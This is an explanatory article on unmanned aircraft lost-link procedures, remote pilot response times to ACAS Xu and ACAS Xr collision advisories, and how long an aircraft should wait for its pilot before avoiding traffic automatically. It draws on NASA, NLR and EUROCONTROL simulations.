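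Some designs respond in the same way whether the pilot doesn't answer or the link has failed. *Evaluating technologies and mechanisms for the automated/autonomous operation of UAS* (Pastor, Royo and colleagues, 2011) describes an onboard manager that prepares a response to a failure or emergency and shows it to the pilot for approval. If the pilot doesn't answer, or the link has failed, the manager may apply the response itself. This is reasonable for an engine fault, since the aircraft has to go somewhere and somebody agreed on the route before take-off. For traffic, waiting is more likely to help if the link still works, because a silent pilot may be talking to the controller and about to answer, and a few more seconds could bring a better decision. On a dead link, no answer can arrive unless the link recovers. A pilot with a working link can also cancel a manoeuvre after it has begun.

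### Code 7400, a programmed route and a telephone call

Once the system declares the link lost, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400, which marks it on controllers' screens. Aircraft already had codes for a radio failure (7600) and for a general emergency (7700). CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, supported a separate code in its *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), which would leave the aircraft able to signal a further problem, such as an engine failure. The changeover to 7400 took time, and the FAA warned its controllers in 2016 that some unmanned aircraft would still send 7600 after losing their link.

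In the general scheme that Sakakeeny and colleagues describe, the aircraft usually continues along its current route for a set time. This gives controllers time to notice the code, look up what the aircraft will do next and move other traffic. The aircraft then begins the main part of its procedure, which may take it to its destination, another airport or a holding point where it circles. If the link returns, the pilot and controller still have to agree on how to return the flight to its normal plan.

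Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations*, the lost-link procedure depends on the type of aircraft and must appear in the authorisation for the flight, and controllers need the information in its simplest form. According to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a complete procedure includes the route, altitudes, points for circling, arrangements for communication, and places to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft.

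Controllers' work would be easier if every aircraft that lost its link behaved the same way. RTCA's *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023), known as DO-400, offers common procedures from taxiing to landing. An arriving aircraft first flies to the last point for which it has clearance, then completes its standard arrival route if it is on one. It then goes to the start of the instrument approach in its flight plan, flies the approach and lands. DO-400 is industry guidance, and Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* notes that the FAA would have to consider it formally before it became official. International operating rules may come later than the rules for the link itself. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the part of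 Annex 6 on remotely piloted aircraft to November 2030.

Making the aircraft's path predictable can lengthen the flight. Pastor and colleagues consider an aircraft that leaves a long straight leg of its route for an emergency route home. If it turns towards the emergency route as soon as the link fails, controllers cannot know its path beforehand, because the path depends on where the link failed. If it must first continue to a fixed point on the leg, controllers know the path, but the aircraft stays in the air longer. The longer flight is acceptable when only the link has failed, since the aircraft can still fly normally, but it is more dangerous if the engine is failing too.

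The pilot normally talks to the controller through the aircraft's own radio, so a lost link also cuts off that conversation, and the pilot has to telephone. Participants in simulations at Rotterdam in November 2020, which Bleakley and Sunil summarise, concluded that the pilot should make the call because the pilot is more likely to notice the failure. The pilot should normally call the last control facility in contact with the aircraft, but should call the approach controller during take-off and the next control centre on the route during a handover between sectors. The participants also wanted the procedure to specify the aircraft's altitudes as well as its horizontal route, and to put holding points away from the main traffic flows.

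The software that carries out a lost-link procedure can fail at the same time as the link. Controllers rely on the published procedure when they clear a path for the aircraft. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base by itself, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its ground crew regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

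### What the aircraft can still avoid

Lost-link procedures are based heavily on the procedures for crewed aircraft whose radios fail. In both cases controllers can't give instructions and have to predict the aircraft's path. But a pilot with a broken radio can still look out of the window and turn away from a glider, while a remote pilot who has lost the link can't do either. The CAA still expects unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety standards as crewed aircraft on the same kind of flight in the same airspace.

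When the link is lost, the aircraft's sensors may keep working and its software may keep calculating which headings are safe. But the guidance for staying well clear only offers options, and the pilot who chooses between them no longer receives it. A class 1 aircraft has no software to select a manoeuvre, so it cannot avoid traffic. A class 2 aircraft can still escape from an intruder whose transponder reports height, if its autopilot follows TCAS II advisories automatically. A class 3 aircraft could respond automatically to all traffic, though the ACAS Xu standard does not cover automatic manoeuvring.

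Losing contact with the pilot matters least in airspace classes A to C, where controllers can move all other traffic out of the way. Elsewhere, nobody takes over the remote pilot's duty to keep clear of aircraft flying visually. A class 2 aircraft's radar may detect a glider that has no transponder, yet the aircraft may still fly straight at it, and then only the glider's pilot can prevent the collision.

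### The Rotterdam simulation

General Atomics and NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, tested a lost-link encounter with a complete set of pilots and controllers. They used a simulation because no operating approval at the time allowed such tests in real traffic. The simulated aircraft, a SkyGuardian with a 24-metre wingspan and a top speed of 210 knots, flew in the airspace around Rotterdam with class 2 equipment and automatic resolution advisories.

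The remote pilot was a serving MQ-9A pilot from the Dutch air force with more than eight years' flight experience. Three retired controllers, each with at least 30 years' experience, handled tower, approach and en-route traffic. Five other pilots flew the surrounding aircraft. The team prepared 31 scenarios, chose the ten that seemed most demanding or interesting, and planned two days for them.

Several of the other scenarios show what a pilot contributes while the link works. In one, the aircraft was surveying an area next to an airway when the system warned of a conflict with an airliner. The pilot saw that the next programmed turn would come before the predicted loss of well clear, so did nothing. About 20 seconds later the aircraft turned and the alert ended. The software had projected the current flight path without accounting for the planned turn.

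In another scenario, the aircraft flew at 2,000 feet over the port, in uncontrolled airspace, while two intruders without transponders flew haphazardly through the survey area. The pilot repeatedly turned away, mostly following the right-of-way rules but departing from them when an intruder ignored them. The pilot's workload was very high, and in some cases the aircraft still lost well clear. If the link had failed, TCAS II would have issued no advisory against either intruder.

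A fixed response can also make things worse. In one incident, an aircraft was approaching to land when a helicopter turned in close behind and above it. The aircraft's pilot followed the prescribed response to a warning, as software with the same rule would have done, and abandoned the approach and climbed. This brought the aircraft closer to the helicopter, and the pilot said afterwards that turning left would have been easier and safer.

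In the lost-link scenario, the aircraft lost its link while climbing away from Rotterdam. It changed its transponder code to 7400, turned southeast and flew towards a holding point at 3,000 feet, its last cleared altitude. About 20 seconds after the link failed, the remote pilot telephoned the approach controller, and the two confirmed what the aircraft would do.

On the way to the holding point, the aircraft came into conflict with a Boeing 737 that had just taken off. TCAS II issued a traffic alert and soon afterwards a resolution advisory. The organisers had told the Boeing's pilot to ignore the advisory, so the airliner took no avoiding action. The unmanned aircraft descended automatically, as its own advisory required. When TCAS II indicated that the conflict was over, the unmanned aircraft climbed back to 3,000 feet by itself and continued to the holding point. It circled twice before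 the link came back and the pilot resumed radio contact.

The remote pilot did not know about the conflict or the descent at the time. The controller could see both because the simulator displayed resolution advisories on the radar screen, a feature that real Dutch controllers did not have. The pilot would have liked to hear about the descent by telephone in case the link returned during it or just after. Without that information, a pilot who regains control and finds the aircraft below its assigned altitude might order a climb towards the intruder. Bleakley and Sunil recommend that controllers pass it on when they have time. They also want a procedure for ending the telephone call, since the controller could not tell exactly when radio contact had resumed and the pilot was unsure when to hang up.

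The participants then debated whether the aircraft should return to its earlier altitude or stay at the new one. They argued for a return because controllers could predict it. An aircraft that stayed where the manoeuvre ended might have left controlled airspace, or might be flying between standard levels, so that controllers would have to keep other traffic away from more than one level. A return could bring back the original conflict, but the participants accepted this because TCAS II could act again and the controller could instruct the other aircraft.

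For the simulator, the team had reduced the descent rate for an initial advisory to 500 feet per minute to suit the aircraft's modest performance. In half a minute at that rate, the aircraft would descend from 3,000 to 2,750 feet, less than 1,000 feet from traffic at either 2,000 or 3,000. Controlled airspace around Rotterdam extends down to 1,500 feet or lower, and the aircraft would need three minutes to descend that far. Blocked levels were therefore a more realistic problem here than leaving controlled airspace.

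The participants agreed on an automatic return, and Bleakley and Sunil recommend it as the standard behaviour after an avoidance manoeuvre during a lost link. Their case is persuasive for controlled airspace with good radar coverage. The climb back is less safe where there may be gliders or light aircraft without transponders, because TCAS II cannot protect the aircraft from them and the pilot cannot check the display. The wider question of when an aircraft should end a manoeuvre has more possible answers than these two.

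This was one encounter with one remote pilot. The aircraft flew only the version in which it returned, and the participants compared that with the alternative in discussion. The organisers had to stage mistakes to produce any conflicts, and the remote pilot, unlike the controllers, had heard the details of this scenario beforehand. The run shows that automatic avoidance, a programmed route and a telephone call can work together, but not how often they would fail. It also included no intruder without a transponder during the lost link.

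### Lost-link routes through real traffic

The organisers arranged the Rotterdam aircraft's one conflict. To find out how much traffic a lost-link aircraft would meet on an ordinary day, Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA simulated flights to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas. They placed a model of the Cessna 208, a small cargo plane, among about 4,700 real flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022. They assumed that the link failed completely and never came back.

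The researchers compared nine routes. Four followed the normal flight plans from different cities, four followed the lost-link procedures from the same cities, and the ninth was a detour around the busiest airspace. They sent eleven aircraft along each route at ten-minute intervals and counted how many other aircraft each one approached too closely. Two aircraft were too close if they were less than 1,000 feet apart vertically and less than either 5 or 3 nautical miles apart horizontally. Controllers use the 5-mile distance en route and the 3-mile distance near airports.

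| Flight from | Normal route, median count at 5 / 3 miles | Lost-link route, median count at 5 / 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Austin | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| Little Rock | 6 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Shreveport | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 |
| Shreveport, with detour | – | 4 / 3 |

The Shreveport result follows from the procedure. An aircraft that has not yet joined a standard arrival route must fly directly to the start of the instrument approach. From Shreveport, to the southeast, the direct path passes over Dallas Fort Worth International, one of the busiest airports in the world. Controllers could easily predict this path but would have to move a lot of traffic out of its way. The detour halved the median count.

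These counts measure disruption better than danger. Three nautical miles is about 36 times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision, and the recorded aircraft could not react as real ones would. Controllers would have moved many of them, and the simulated Cessna had no detect and avoid system. The study also covers only one morning of good weather at one destination. Even so, in the most extreme case, the number of aircraft met on the same route ranged from zero to eight depending on when the flight took place, so an organisation planning a lost-link route can't judge it from the map alone.

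The researchers leave open whether link failures are rare enough for unmanned cargo planes to use the same routes as crewed ones, or disruptive enough to require detours or more reliable links.

### Small drones

Small drones usually have simpler procedures. Most return to their take-off point, hover until the link comes back or the battery runs low, or land where they are. DO-400 does not cover the small drones that fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules, or recreational ones. ASTM defines the link timeout as the time between when the system confirms a lost link and when the procedure begins. As with the decision time for large aircraft, a longer timeout avoids unnecessary returns but lets the drone carry on for longer without a pilot.

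A small drone often flies within sight of its pilot, which makes some failures less serious. Pilot Institute's *Lost Link Emergency Procedures* explains that if only the downlink fails, the pilot may still be able to steer by watching the drone. If the uplink fails, the pilot can at least warn others. CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link* tells the pilot to check the signal indicator and then call out "Lost Link" to the crew and anyone nearby.

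None of the three standard routines includes avoiding other aircraft. A typical return begins with a climb to a preset height, so that the drone clears trees and buildings, and continues in a straight line. The climb can take it into the path of a low-flying helicopter. Many drones have cameras or other sensors for obstacles, but these work over short distances and are better suited to detecting walls than aircraft approaching at 100 knots. Some drones also receive the position broadcasts of crewed aircraft and show a warning on the pilot's screen, but the pilot can't act on it without a way to send commands. Hovering makes the drone's position predictable, but the drone won't move if a helicopter approaches. Landing removes it from the air soonest but puts people below at greater risk.

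The best choice therefore depends on the location. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a plan for drones that deliver parts to offshore wind farms. If something goes wrong, the drone returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to protect workers and turbines. A drone carrying relief supplies over a disaster area does not have this last resort, because nobody can know beforehand where a crash would be safe.

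Nagarajan and colleagues also imagine a larger cargo drone whose route crosses a motorway, where rescue helicopters responding to an accident block the way. A route home programmed before take-off could lead through them, so they argue for software that can plan a new route during the flight. Such software would need data on the helicopters, from the drone's own sensors or from a source that does not depend on the failed link. It would also make the drone's path harder for the helicopter pilots to predict.

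## How well do remote pilots respond to collision warnings, and does automation help?

Only automatic avoidance can help when the link is lost, because the pilot's commands can't reach the aircraft. The case for using it even when the link works depends on how well the pilot would have avoided the collision. In 2019 NASA ran several experiments on this with simulated ACAS Xu advisories. Pilots had the usual five seconds to respond to the first advisory in an encounter and 2.5 seconds for each later one.

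### Two interfaces, two sets of response times

*ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) describes two small experiments from March of that year. In the first, five pilots flew a simulated MQ-9 from a ground control station. All five normally flew crewed aircraft and knew TCAS II. The researchers sent them prepared advisories in place of live ACAS Xu output. Some advisories called for a turn, some for a climb or descent, and some for both, either together or eight seconds apart. The pilots had no other traffic, controller or second task to deal with.

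On average, the pilots took 7.42 seconds to send the command for a turn, 4.52 seconds for a climb or descent, and 9.08 seconds for a combined manoeuvre. Only the responses to vertical advisories met the five-second limit. When a second advisory followed the first, they took 7.50 seconds to add a turn and 5.20 seconds to add a climb or descent, at least twice the 2.5 seconds allowed.

The pilots understood the advisories and followed all but one promptly. In the exception, the pilot changed heading before starting a vertical manoeuvre. A text box spelling out the advisory made pilots fly the exact target heading twice as often, but neither the text box nor rewording the spoken alert made them respond faster. Much of the delay came from entering the command, which was simpler for vertical manoeuvres than for turns.

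*ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA's full simulation in June. NASA had changed the interface beforehand so that the ground station filled in the new heading or vertical speed and the pilot only had to click "Send". The 16 participants were active-duty military remote pilots. Their task was harder than in March, with live ACAS Xu software, imperfect sensor data, background traffic, controllers on the radio, chat messages and staged system failures.

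The June pilots responded to first advisories in 2.89 seconds on average, and 97% of responses were within the time limit. They responded to later advisories in 2.68 seconds on average, and 70% were within the limit. The pilots and the advisories also differed from those in March, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the button. But the extra tasks should have slowed the June pilots down, so the interface is the most likely reason for most of the improvement.

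These times end when the pilot sends the command. DO-365 allows delays of up to one second for the downlink, half a second for the display and one second for the uplink, according to *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024). If the measured times include none of these delays, the June average could rise to about 5.4 seconds by the time the command reaches the aircraft.

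The June pilots complied with 94% of vertical advisories and about the same share of first orders to turn, but with only 51% of later changes to the target heading. ACAS Xu gave four or five target headings in a typical turn, and the display made no sound when the target changed. Pilots who were already turning the right way often saw no reason to enter a new heading, so the 51% figure understates their willingness to comply. The next version of the software changed the target heading less often.

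Pilots took much longer to respond to the earlier corrective alert, about 17 seconds on average, because they had to choose a manoeuvre and normally agree on it with the controller. This was usually fast enough against intruders that broadcast their positions, and the aircraft lost well clear in only 5% of those encounters. Six of the nine losses came from a display fault that showed some altitudes as safe when the aircraft couldn't reach them in time. The other three involved an early return to course, a poor choice of manoeuvre and a long wait for the controller.

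The pilots often ran out of time when only the radar could detect the intruder. The radar range was 6.7 nautical miles, the intruder came head-on, and the corrective alert lasted only 16 seconds on average before an advisory replaced it. In 37 of 65 such encounters the advisory came before the pilot had manoeuvred, and the aircraft lost well clear in 35%. Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020) found in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* that fast responses to the advisories kept the losses of separation small.

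### Automatic execution with an override

The second March experiment tested automation with five remote pilots on active duty. They flew one trial manually. In another, the aircraft carried out each advisory immediately and the pilot could override it, an arrangement that corresponds to Melega's level 6. In the last two trials the aircraft also returned to its course by itself, and in one of these a voice announced "Executing" and "Returning".

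Pilots needed two steps to override the automation. During an automatic climb, for example, the station rejected any new vertical command until the pilot clicked "Disengage". This was meant to stop pilots from contradicting an advisory by accident. The researchers also staged failures in which the display showed the automation as engaged but the aircraft did not manoeuvre. No alarm sounded, so pilots had to notice the failure themselves.

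| | Flying manually | After a hidden automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot begins to respond | 2.23 seconds | 8.73 seconds |
| Pilot sends the command | 6.13 seconds | 14.93 seconds |

The failure therefore added 8.8 seconds. Pilots needed 6.5 of those to notice it, and the longer override procedure took the other 2.3. An advisory may come only half a minute before the aircraft would meet, so a 15-second delay could use up half the time available. Sadler had predicted in the study plan, *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis* (2019), that pilots would be slow to notice. These pilots saw repeated failures within a few hours, so they had reason to watch for them. A pilot whose automation had worked for years might take longer to notice one.

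Sadler, Rorie and colleagues (2020) report in *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* that all five pilots still found the automation useful, but only three were highly comfortable with automatic avoidance. Four were comfortable with the automatic return. The pilots' favourite version combined both functions with the spoken announcements. Without the announcements, they ranked the combination below automatic avoidance alone.

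Four of the five found the override too cumbersome and wanted any new command from the pilot to take effect at once. They also disliked how suddenly the aircraft turned back. Pilots took four to eight seconds to notice that the conflict was over and call the controller, and by then the aircraft was already returning to its course. Rorie and colleagues suggest having the pilot approve the return first. Their briefing doesn't include workload scores, although the plan called for them, or report how often pilots overrode automation that was working properly.

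### Helicopter pilots and ACAS Xr

Later NASA work compared manual and automatic responses more fully, but with pilots on board. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) reports on 12 helicopter pilots in a simulated electric aircraft. Each pilot flew ten encounters manually and ten with automatic avoidance and return. The encounters produced many losses of well clear because the researchers had told the pilots to ignore the earlier alerts and wait for the advisory.

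| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the manoeuvre | 2.05 seconds on average | Within 1 second |
| Encounters that lost well clear | 65 of 120 | 68 of 120 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Advisories the pilot contradicted | 8 | 9 |
| Average duration of a turn | 32 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Workload, from 6 (lowest) to 42 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| Pilots who preferred it | 5 | 7 |

The autopilot responded about a second sooner than the pilots but did not measurably improve safety. It turned at the standard rate that ACAS Xr assumes, while the pilots turned faster and resolved the conflict about four seconds earlier. Workload scores were low with and without automation, and the difference between them was small.

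The pilots could help by overriding automatic manoeuvres that might create a new danger. They only had to move the stick to take control, and they did so in 8 of the 120 automatic avoidance manoeuvres, most often because the aircraft was getting close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data. The pilots also stopped 14 of the 120 automatic returns, usually because the autopilot was about to fly a full circle back to its route and could have met the same intruder again.

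Pilots also rejected advisories near the ground when they flew every manoeuvre themselves. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues tested six helicopter pilots in a moving simulator in August 2022. In one hover condition, the ACAS Xr software could order descents at low altitude, and the pilots failed to comply fully with 46% of advisories, always because of the terrain. There were four simulated near mid-air collisions, all on approach to landing, split evenly between the version of the software that still issued advisories there and the version that didn't.

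NASA first tested ACAS Xr in flight in October 2023, with two test pilots alternating in a helicopter. The pilots never overrode an advisory, although they judged the guidance unacceptable in three encounters, including one where the helicopter turned through 122 degrees. Rorie and Smith suggest that the pilots may have let the manoeuvres continue because they could see the other helicopter and knew the test conditions. In one encounter, the automation kept turning the helicopter after ACAS Xr had cancelled the turn, and the pilot caught the fault.

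Manual responses averaged 2 seconds in cruise but nearly 7 seconds at low speed, where the pilots also had to fly the helicopter by hand and coordinate with the other crew by radio. One pilot was so busy that he missed a corrective alert. These averages come from only two advisories in cruise and three at low speed, so they suggest that workload slows responses but don't establish by how much.

Remote pilots probably can't match the fastest of these times. A helicopter pilot moves a stick, whereas the ACAS Xu pilots used a mouse and keyboard. The helicopter pilots also flew under visual rules and didn't need a controller's approval before responding to a corrective alert.

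### How a model turns pilots into delays and errors

Safety studies need far more encounters than people can fly in a simulator, so researchers replace the pilot with a model. Stroeve and colleagues describe one that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed with NLR and the technology firm NTT Data. It covers both well clear guidance and advisories.

The simulated pilot first reads the guidance and chooses a manoeuvre. Suppose the display warns against every heading from 22.5 degrees left to 37.5 degrees right, and the pilot adds a margin of 7.5 degrees. The pilot can then turn 30 degrees left or 45 degrees right, and normally picks the smaller turn. The model's other settings determine whether the pilot responds at all, whether the response is horizontal, vertical or both, and how sharply the aircraft manoeuvres.

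The response time is a sum of separate delays:

first response = link and display delay + preparation + action

Later responses omit the preparation time. When the pilot consults a controller about well clear guidance, the model adds a delay. It can use fixed values or draw the action time from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly short but a few are very long. It draws this time once per encounter, so the pilot is consistently quick or slow throughout it. The model does not represent a pilot who answers the first advisory promptly and is then distracted.

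The NLR model has 26 settings without random variation and 40 with it, and users have to choose the values, for instance from experiments like NASA's. An earlier model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory took its delays directly from pilot experiments, but it covered a different guidance system and did not include resolution advisories. The NLR model represents pilot errors mainly as missing or partial responses. It does not simulate a pilot misreading the display, which a real pilot might do.

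Stroeve and colleagues ran 72 encounters between two unmanned aircraft that both carried ACAS Xu. With perfect sensors and pilots who followed well clear guidance in both dimensions, the aircraft lost well clear in 2.8% of encounters when most responses took 4.5 seconds. Adding ten seconds for the controller raised this to 9.7%. When the pilots ignored the well clear guidance and followed only the collision avoidance advisories, the aircraft lost well clear in 75% of encounters.

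Yet in one encounter the faster pilots did worse. Each aircraft turned away from the other, turned back as soon as the guidance allowed, and then had to turn away again, a pattern engineers call a livelock. They stayed well clear of each other, but were still manoeuvring when the simulation ended, five minutes after they would originally have met. The two aircraft flew a combined 53,400 extra feet horizontally. With the ten-second controller delay, they got past each other and flew only 16,800 extra feet.

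Random sensor errors broke the livelock in seven of ten repeat runs. An earlier version of the study, *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* by Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, used slower aircraft, and the livelock broke in only three of ten runs. Real pilots might end a livelock sooner, since the model leaves out right-of-way rules and has no controller watching both aircraft. But an autopilot that followed the guidance exactly would behave much like the modelled pilot, and Stroeve and colleagues warn that automatic responses could cause livelocks.

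In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional remote pilots videos of simulated encounters and asked what they thought of the modelled pilot's decisions. With ACAS Xu guidance, the modelled pilot turned left, away from the intruder, and then repeatedly turned back and away again. Participants who disagreed with the first turn often wanted to turn right and pass behind the intruder. On a scale from 0 to 100%, average agreement with the turns fell as low as 42% in the later stages.

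The participants also saw a system that uses both aircraft's planned routes to propose a complete path around the conflict. Eight of the nine preferred it to ACAS Xu, and the other had no preference. NLR developed that system and helped run the experiment, and the participants only watched. Even so, their disagreement with the modelled pilot matters for ACAS Xu, because developers tune such systems in simulations that rely on assumptions about how pilots behave. If real pilots would turn the other way, the system may not work as well for them as it does in simulation.

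### Does a slow pilot justify an aircraft that acts alone?

Pilots missed the deadline in the March experiments, which seems to support having the aircraft manoeuvre by itself. The June results weaken that case, because a better interface brought nearly all first responses within five seconds. But both sets of response times are probably faster than pilots would achieve on a real flight, where an advisory might interrupt hours of routine monitoring. In March, pilots faced eight advisory encounters in each 45-minute trial. Smith and colleagues, whose pilots met ten in about 50 minutes, call the response times they measured the fastest one could reasonably expect.

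No pilot in these experiments supervised more than one aircraft. A pilot supervising several would first have to work out which one was in danger, and might be dealing with another when the alert came. The slow responses in the low-speed flight tests suggest that this would lengthen the delay, but they can't show by how much.

Automation has to be reliable to outperform a prepared pilot. In June, 3% of first responses missed the five-second limit. An automatic system that responds within a second would miss it less often if it failed to start in fewer than 3% of encounters. In practice, its failure rate would need to be even lower, because a pilot who has to discover a hidden failure may respond about ten seconds late, while a pilot flying manually may miss the limit only slightly. The flight-test fault occurred in one of about a dozen automated encounters, but it came from research software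 and doesn't indicate how often certified equipment would fail.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the problems that needless manoeuvres could cause. The two March experiments and two ACAS Xr simulations had no background traffic, so a climb could not take the aircraft towards a third aircraft. Most of the scripted intruders were also real threats, so following the advisory was the right choice more often than it might be in service. The June simulation included other traffic and two controllers, who found the manoeuvres acceptable. But both controllers had taken part in similar research before, and Monk and colleagues collected their views only informally.

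The case for automation is therefore strongest for resolution advisories, because the system has already chosen the manoeuvre, pilots nearly always follow it, and waiting for the pilot to click mostly adds delay. Terrain is the main exception in these studies, and handling it requires better data in the software and an easy override. DO-365 permits automatic responses to advisories but assumes that pilots respond manually to the earlier alerts. The 17 seconds that pilots spend on a corrective alert include choosing a manoeuvre and talking to the controller, and an autopilot that only followed the coloured bands would do neither.

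## How long should the aircraft wait for its pilot before acting?

In NASA's simulations, pilots took about three seconds to send a manoeuvre that the software had already chosen, and about 17 seconds when they had to choose one and consult the controller. Some encounters leave time for either response, some only for the quicker one, and some for neither. An aircraft that may act without its pilot therefore needs a wait time, which is the longest it can hold its course while waiting for a command and still avoid the intruder by itself.

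### The time budget

The calculation works backwards from the moment when the two aircraft would be closest:

available wait = time to closest approach − time to fly the manoeuvre − onboard delay − margin

The onboard delay is the time the software needs to confirm the threat plus the time the aircraft needs to respond to its controls. The margin allows for sensor errors and for an intruder that turns or climbs. Asking the pilot first makes sense only if

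available wait > link delay in both directions + pilot's response time

Melega also subtracts the transmission time, and the remainder is the time the pilot has to veto the action. This version has no margin, so it gives the last moment at which the aircraft can act.

If a radar detects an oncoming intruder at 6 nautical miles and the closing speed is 400 knots, the two aircraft will meet in 54 seconds. The target is for the unmanned aircraft to pass 500 feet above the intruder, five times the height difference that defines a near mid-air collision. The calculation allows two seconds for the onboard delay and five for the margin. The table compares climbs at two rates with a turn.

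| | Climb at 1,000 feet per minute | Climb at 500 feet per minute | Turn of 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 54 seconds | 54 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Time to fly the manoeuvre | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Onboard delay and margin | 7 seconds | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Available wait | 17 seconds | None (13 seconds short) | 27 seconds |

The faster-climbing aircraft can wait 17 seconds. With the 2.5 seconds of link and display delay that DO-365 allows, an average pilot would need about 5.4 seconds to approve a proposed climb, but 19.5 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and agree on it with the controller. The aircraft therefore has time to get approval for a climb, but not to wait for the pilot to work out a manoeuvre. A careful designer would also allow for slower-than-average pilots.

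The slower-climbing aircraft has no time to wait for its pilot. Even if it starts climbing at once, it will gain more than 400 feet but less than the required 500. The time it can wait depends heavily on the miss distance the designer requires. If 250 feet were enough, the slower aircraft could wait the same 17 seconds as the faster one. But 250 feet may be too little, because altitude readings contain errors and the intruder may climb too.

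Earlier detection would also let the aircraft wait longer. To wait 17 seconds and still gain 500 feet, the slower climber would have to detect the intruder 84 seconds ahead, at 9.3 nautical miles. Melega calculates the extra range needed for a veto by multiplying the closing speed by the sum of the veto time and the transmission time. At 400 knots, a ten-second veto with 2.5 seconds of transmission requires another 1.4 nautical miles of range. That may be too far for a small radar, though not for transponder replies and position broadcasts.

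A turn is often quicker than a climb for an aircraft that climbs poorly. The table assumes a speed of 170 knots, which *On the design of UAS horizontal separation maneuvers*, by Pastor, Perez-Batlle and colleagues, gives as the cruise speed of the Predator B, or MQ-9. At that speed and the standard turn rate of 3 degrees per second, an aircraft moves about 2,500 feet sideways in 20 seconds, five times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. However, TCAS II doesn't order turns, so a class 2 aircraft would need its pilot or additional software to choose one. Pastor and colleagues also point out that large unmanned aircraft can't bank steeply at cruise altitude, which slows their turns. The aircraft could descend instead, but if it climbs poorly, it would then need a long time to regain its height.

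Pastor and colleagues studied the much larger separations that controllers maintain. An MQ-9 flying head-on towards an Airbus A320 travelling at 500 knots has to turn about 50 degrees, five minutes before they would meet, to stay 10 nautical miles away. A Global Hawk, which cruises at 300 knots, has to turn only about 20 degrees. When the airliner approached from behind, the MQ-9 could not reach 10 miles of separation with five minutes' notice, even by turning 80 degrees. Five minutes before a head-on meeting, the MQ-9 and the airliner are 56 nautical miles apart, which is far beyond radar range, so a slow aircraft can count on this much time only against traffic that broadcasts its position.

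How long the aircraft can wait also depends on what it is trying to prevent. At a closing speed of 400 knots, the aircraft in the example lose well clear when they are 4 nautical miles apart, only 18 seconds after the radar detects the intruder. The faster climber, at 1,000 feet per minute, needs 27 seconds to gain the 450 feet that would preserve well clear. It can wait 17 seconds and still avoid a collision, but it can't stay well clear by climbing, even if it starts as soon as the radar detects the intruder.

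### What it costs to act too early or too late

An aircraft that acts too early loses whatever the pilot might have contributed. Tadema and Theunissen (2008) note in *Design and evaluation of a GUI for operator involvement* that in a fully autonomous system, every false threat causes an unnecessary manoeuvre.

A few seconds can matter on approaches to parallel runways. EUROCONTROL's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010) explains that two aircraft may briefly head towards each other before each turns onto its final approach. An aircraft that reacts immediately abandons its approach unnecessarily, because the conflict would have disappeared when the other aircraft turned.

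The longer an aircraft waits, the harder it has to manoeuvre. To gain 500 feet, it must climb at 1,000 feet per minute if it has 30 seconds left, at 1,500 if it has 20, and at 2,500 if it has 12. According to EUROCONTROL, TCAS II advisories routinely require 1,500 feet per minute and, in extreme cases, 2,500. The first 10 seconds of delay add 500 feet per minute to the required rate, and the next eight add 1,000. An aircraft that can't climb faster than 1,000 feet per minute would gain only 200 feet in the last 12 seconds. Even if a late manoeuvre succeeds, it may take the aircraft farther off course, because the system can weaken its advisory sooner when the aircraft responds promptly.

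Waiting for one more second is worthwhile as long as

chance that the answer arrives in that second × benefit of the answer > added risk from losing that second

Waiting for the pilot is very useful when false alarms are common or the pilot knows something the software doesn't. It adds little risk early in the encounter, but the risk grows quickly towards the end. If the link is dead, there is almost no chance the pilot will answer, so the aircraft should act well before its time budget runs out. The budget is the longest safe wait, which may be longer than the best wait.

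Issuing alerts earlier would give the pilot more time to respond, but EUROCONTROL warns that longer warning times generally lead to more nuisance alerts. TCAS II is especially prone to this because it assesses the horizontal threat from distance alone, so it reacts to some aircraft that would pass safely to one side. An automatic response needs almost no reaction time, so the system can issue alerts later and provide comparable protection with fewer nuisance alerts. Consulting the pilot therefore reduces needless manoeuvres only if the pilot rejects more nuisance alerts than the longer warning time adds.

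### Fixed timeouts and timeouts that depend on the encounter

The simplest rule is a fixed timeout. A timer starts with the alert, and the aircraft acts when it runs out. This rule is easy for pilots to learn and for engineers to test, but no single timeout suits every encounter.

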